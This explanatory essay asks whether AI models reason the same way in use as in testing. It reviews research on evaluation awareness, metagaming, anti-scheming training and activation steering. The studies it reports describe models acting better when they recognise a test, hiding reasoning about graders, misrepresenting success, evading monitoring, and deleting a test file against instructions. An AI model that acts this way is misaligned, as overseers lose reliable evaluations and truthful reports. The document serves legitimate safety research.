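Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives a personal view of its work in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026). He writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or produced serious evidence for it, though many colleagues are still optimistic.

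A former researcher at the Center doubts that its explanations would include the right things. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a useful explanation must cover any tendency to scheme (behaving well only to gain power later), even if that tendency doesn't affect the model's performance. The explanation must also leave out all other details that don't affect performance, and the critic sees no way to do both. In 2026, someone who had returned to the Center replied that it now had much clearer, though perhaps not more comforting, answers to most of the critic's questions.

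*Returning to ARC*, by Christiano, who has returned to lead the Center, describes its plan as a bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding one for a neural network's behaviour is tractable. He thinks it very likely that the explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He still believes that explanations would let researchers train models on the causes of their outputs as well as on the outputs themselves. The Center has done little recent work on this because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

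## What would show that a model reasons in use as it did in testing?

No method can yet reliably detect when a model has switched mechanisms, so most evidence about how a model will behave in use still comes from behavioral tests.

### What a clean test record supports

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1 per cent and *n* at 3,000, that is about 5 per cent. If a model passes all 3,000 tests, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would pass them all less than one time in 20. The upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million inputs takes about three million tests without a failure.

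This conclusion covers only inputs drawn as the tests were. Suppose the flag in the answer-key model is off in every test but on for 1 per cent of the inputs in use. The failure rate in use is then

0.99 × (failure rate with the flag off) + 0.01 × (failure rate with the flag on).

The tests limit the first rate to about 0.1 per cent, but the second could be as high as 100 per cent if the key is always wrong. The total could therefore reach 1.1 per cent. More tests with the flag off would bring that worst case closer to 1 per cent but never below it.

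Researchers can also measure behaviour in use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions. These figures don't depend on any assumption about how well test results predict behaviour in use, but they are available only after the agents have acted.

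### What a claim about mechanism adds

Someone who knows how a model multiplies has a reason to expect correct answers to problems that nobody tested. Extending test results in this way requires four premises:

1. A mechanism M produced the good outputs in the tests.
2. M would also produce good outputs on the new inputs.
3. The model uses M on the new inputs.
4. No other part of the model overrides M there.

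The second premise is easy to overlook. If the flag is on in all the tests and all later use, the answer-key model always copies, so its mechanism never changes. But it will still fail if the key is right in the tests and wrong later. A change of mechanism can also be harmless, as when a model switches from one correct way of multiplying to another. Even with a perfect criterion for sameness, the most we could conclude about later use is what M itself guarantees.

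The third premise also has a sampling problem, because researchers check for a mechanism on a limited set of inputs, even if they hold some back when fitting the alignment map. As a sample, 3,000 successful interventions have the same limit as 3,000 correct answers. Knowing the mechanism still helps, because it suggests which features of an input could matter. If the answer seems to depend only on the two numbers, we can vary everything else, such as the language of the prompt or the presence of a key, instead of waiting for a rare combination to turn up.

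In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes separate safety claims about pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, where misalignment means roughly a tendency to act against what the developers intend. Anthropic argues that unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is very unlikely, but for the context-dependent kind it argues only that the expected harm is low. This difference makes sense, because tests are much better at revealing a fault that appears everywhere than one that depends on certain conditions, such as whether the model recognises that it is in a test.

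### Do models distinguish tests from use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the activations of each of six models, with an AUC-ROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

A difference in a model's activations between a test and ordinary use is, by itself, weak evidence about its reasoning. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, and the model may do nothing with the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to change behaviour because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a gap in compliance above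 1 per cent between the two kinds of setting in only five of 25 models.

When recognising a test does change a model's behaviour, the test can make the model look better or worse than it is. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But o3's written reasoning sometimes described the situation as a test of alignment, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognising the test.

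OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces these remarks to a stage of o3's training before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned alignment testing rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training itself included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

### Weakening the model's representation of a test

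We can learn more about how a model reaches an output by changing what it represents about its situation while keeping the prompt the same. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes such experiments. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent a situation as a test or as unreal. Ten came from a tool that breaks activations into features that people can label. They got the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the activations away from one direction at a time, at every token.

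They did this in scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

| Scenarios | Runs that mentioned a test, before the change | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

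In the mixed scenarios, weakening any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but many had little or no effect on misaligned actions. The 8–9 per cent was the largest effect. Interventions of the same strength on ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so the result doesn't seem to come simply from disturbing the model. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios without any intervention.

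A direction might combine "this is a test" with "behave ethically", so that weakening it removes both. The random features don't control for this. Anthropic thinks it is less likely because the paired prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Parasite features pose a similar problem, where an intervention creates an apparent connection that the model doesn't normally use.

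To see whether the features matter in ordinary runs, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model without intervening. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave. This suggests that recognizing a test plays a small role in unaltered runs. A more direct experiment would set the model's representation of a test to the value it has in real use, instead of shifting it by an amount the experimenter chooses.

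Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test simply makes ethical principles more prominent in the computation. If so, a run in a test and a run in use might follow the same procedure with a different value for one variable, much as both runs of the answer-key model fit an algorithm that includes the flag. The good behaviour in the test wouldn't carry over to runs where the variable has a different value, even though one could reasonably deny that the reasoning has changed.

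By April 2026, Anthropic was also measuring when models recognised a test without saying so. It used a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions, and applied it to its Claude Mythos Preview model just before each response. In simulated audits, 7.6 per cent of responses showed recognition of a test, mostly without mentioning it, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 responses from the company's own coding sessions, only seven (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed recognition.

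The contrast is large, but being real is not the only way coding sessions differ from audits. Audits often involve high stakes, and Anthropic notes that false signs of recognition might be more common in real high-stakes situations. The company's other measure, based on a direction in the activations, agreed only weakly with the written descriptions, so the 7.6 per cent figure depends on which measure is used.

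Weakening three related directions in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, while the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. A difference between two runs can therefore affect one kind of behaviour much more than another.

### Recognising a test and guessing its purpose

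In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts received a high score for evaluation awareness, which means that a judge model linked recognition of a test to a particular choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 per cent. The 7.6 per cent reported for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it counts single responses and doesn't require a link to any choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of how far recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even when the judge correctly links recognition to a choice, the model might have made the same choice without it.

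A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, does measure a change in behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the start of the prompt, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

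The added line gives two pieces of information: that the task is a test and that the test concerns behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested the two separately in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Stating that the task was an evaluation did not significantly change success. Stating the evaluation's purpose raised success substantially when the stated purpose was correct and lowered it substantially when it was incorrect.

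Hsu and Arnesen also compared these tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose. Real tasks and tests can differ in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show that wrong guesses about the purpose caused the gap. The experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence because it shows that stating the purpose can affect the decision.

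But these experiments change the prompt and observe the output, so they don't show the steps between. A model might weigh the warning differently when the purpose differs, or it might follow a separate routine. To tell which, we would have to find the variable that represents the purpose and copy its value from one run into another.

### Can we compare the written reasoning instead?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but two answers can come from different reasoning even when the texts describe the same steps. The text can help produce the answer, because each token becomes input to later runs. But a model can also omit some of the steps it takes or describe steps it doesn't take. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that it had calculated a cosine when it hadn't.

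Suppose training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning discusses a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might keep taking them and stop mentioning them. In the second case, a run from before the training and a run from after it could take the same shortcut even though only the earlier text discusses it, and anyone who compared only the texts would overestimate how much the model's methods had changed.

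OpenAI encountered this uncertainty when studying metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. In one test, a model is given a reason to falsify a log. Between a late stage of o3's ability training and its release, written metagaming in this test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had kept reasoning about graders without writing it down.

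In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, both figures rose over the same period, written metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In a third test, which gives the model an impossible programming task, written metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

Even when a model writes about oversight, matching its reasoning in testing to its reasoning in use requires interpretation. During o3's training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight or feedback, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot this. The word "scoreboard" could have different meanings in two texts, or the same consideration could appear in different words.

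The activations can also suggest reasoning that is missing from the text. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify such files. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions of its activations referred to a grader for about 10 per cent of the tokens. Anthropic didn't test whether any representation of grading affected what the model did. The instructions had also mentioned a reward, so such a representation would be unsurprising even if it played no part in the decision.

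Written reasoning is useful evidence but a poor criterion for whether two runs used the same reasoning. If a model writes that it took an answer from an answer key, we can change the key and see whether the answer changes with it. But a model may also use the key without mentioning it. For the same reason, excluding every run in which a model mentions a test doesn't remove the effects of test recognition. As Anthropic points out, this would work only if models always said when they recognized a test.

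### Matching in the respects that matter

Perhaps two runs need to match only in ways that bear on the property we want to check. To make this more precise, we can look for the least detailed algorithm that still predicts whether the property holds, including when we intervene. Two runs match relative to that property if they follow the same path through this algorithm.

Suppose we want to know whether the answer-key model will be right even when the key is wrong. The algorithm needs to distinguish multiplying from copying, but it doesn't need to record whether a multiplication involved a carry. If we want to know only whether the model will answer with a number, multiplying and copying can count as the same.

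Asking about a particular property has an advantage over asking for sameness in general, because the property helps to choose the level of detail. This also answers Filan's objection that the system that behaves well until day 50 is doing the same thing every day. A description that predicts whether the system will behave well on a given day has to include something that changes on day 50, such as the result of the date check. It can leave out an unfamiliar addition that doesn't affect how the system treats its users.

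A short list of relevant respects would also make testing more efficient. Suppose a property depends only on two yes-or-no variables, such as whether the model represents the situation as a test and whether it has an opportunity to misbehave. We could divide 3,000 tests equally among the four combinations. If the model passes them all, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for any one combination is below about 0.4 per cent. To have that confidence in all four limits at once, we would have to raise them to about 0.6 per cent. These limits are looser than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 clean tests would give for the overall failure rate, but they would hold however often each combination occurred in use, provided that nothing else mattered and that the tests represented each combination fairly.

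On this approach, we could have good reason to trust test results even if the model recognised every test. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. We could check for it by changing the model's representation of a test and seeing whether the property we tested for still holds. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, the financial-crime scenarios passed this kind of check, but the mixed temptations did not. The check has to use situations where the property could fail, because recognising a test may make no difference until the model has an opportunity to misbehave.

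The main difficulty is knowing which differences between testing and use matter. Hsu and Arnesen's results show how easily a researcher could choose the wrong one. Someone who varied only whether the model was told that a task was an evaluation would have found no significant effect, and might have concluded that tests and use matched without ever varying the evaluation's purpose.

The comparison may also need to account for monitoring. OpenAI considers a model that behaves well only when it represents itself as monitored. Such a model could behave well in tests and in most ordinary use, but differently where strict data protection suggests that nobody keeps a record. Comparing all tests with all use could miss this, because the important difference is between two kinds of use.

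The difficulty also grows as the property gets broader. We can probably list what affects whether a model multiplies correctly. But for a property such as "never causes serious harm", almost any feature of a situation could matter in combination with others, and nobody knows how to make a complete list. Records from real use, like those Zhang examined, can help extend a partial one. If a model fails in use in a way it never did in tests, comparing the two sets of runs may reveal a relevant difference that nobody had thought to test.
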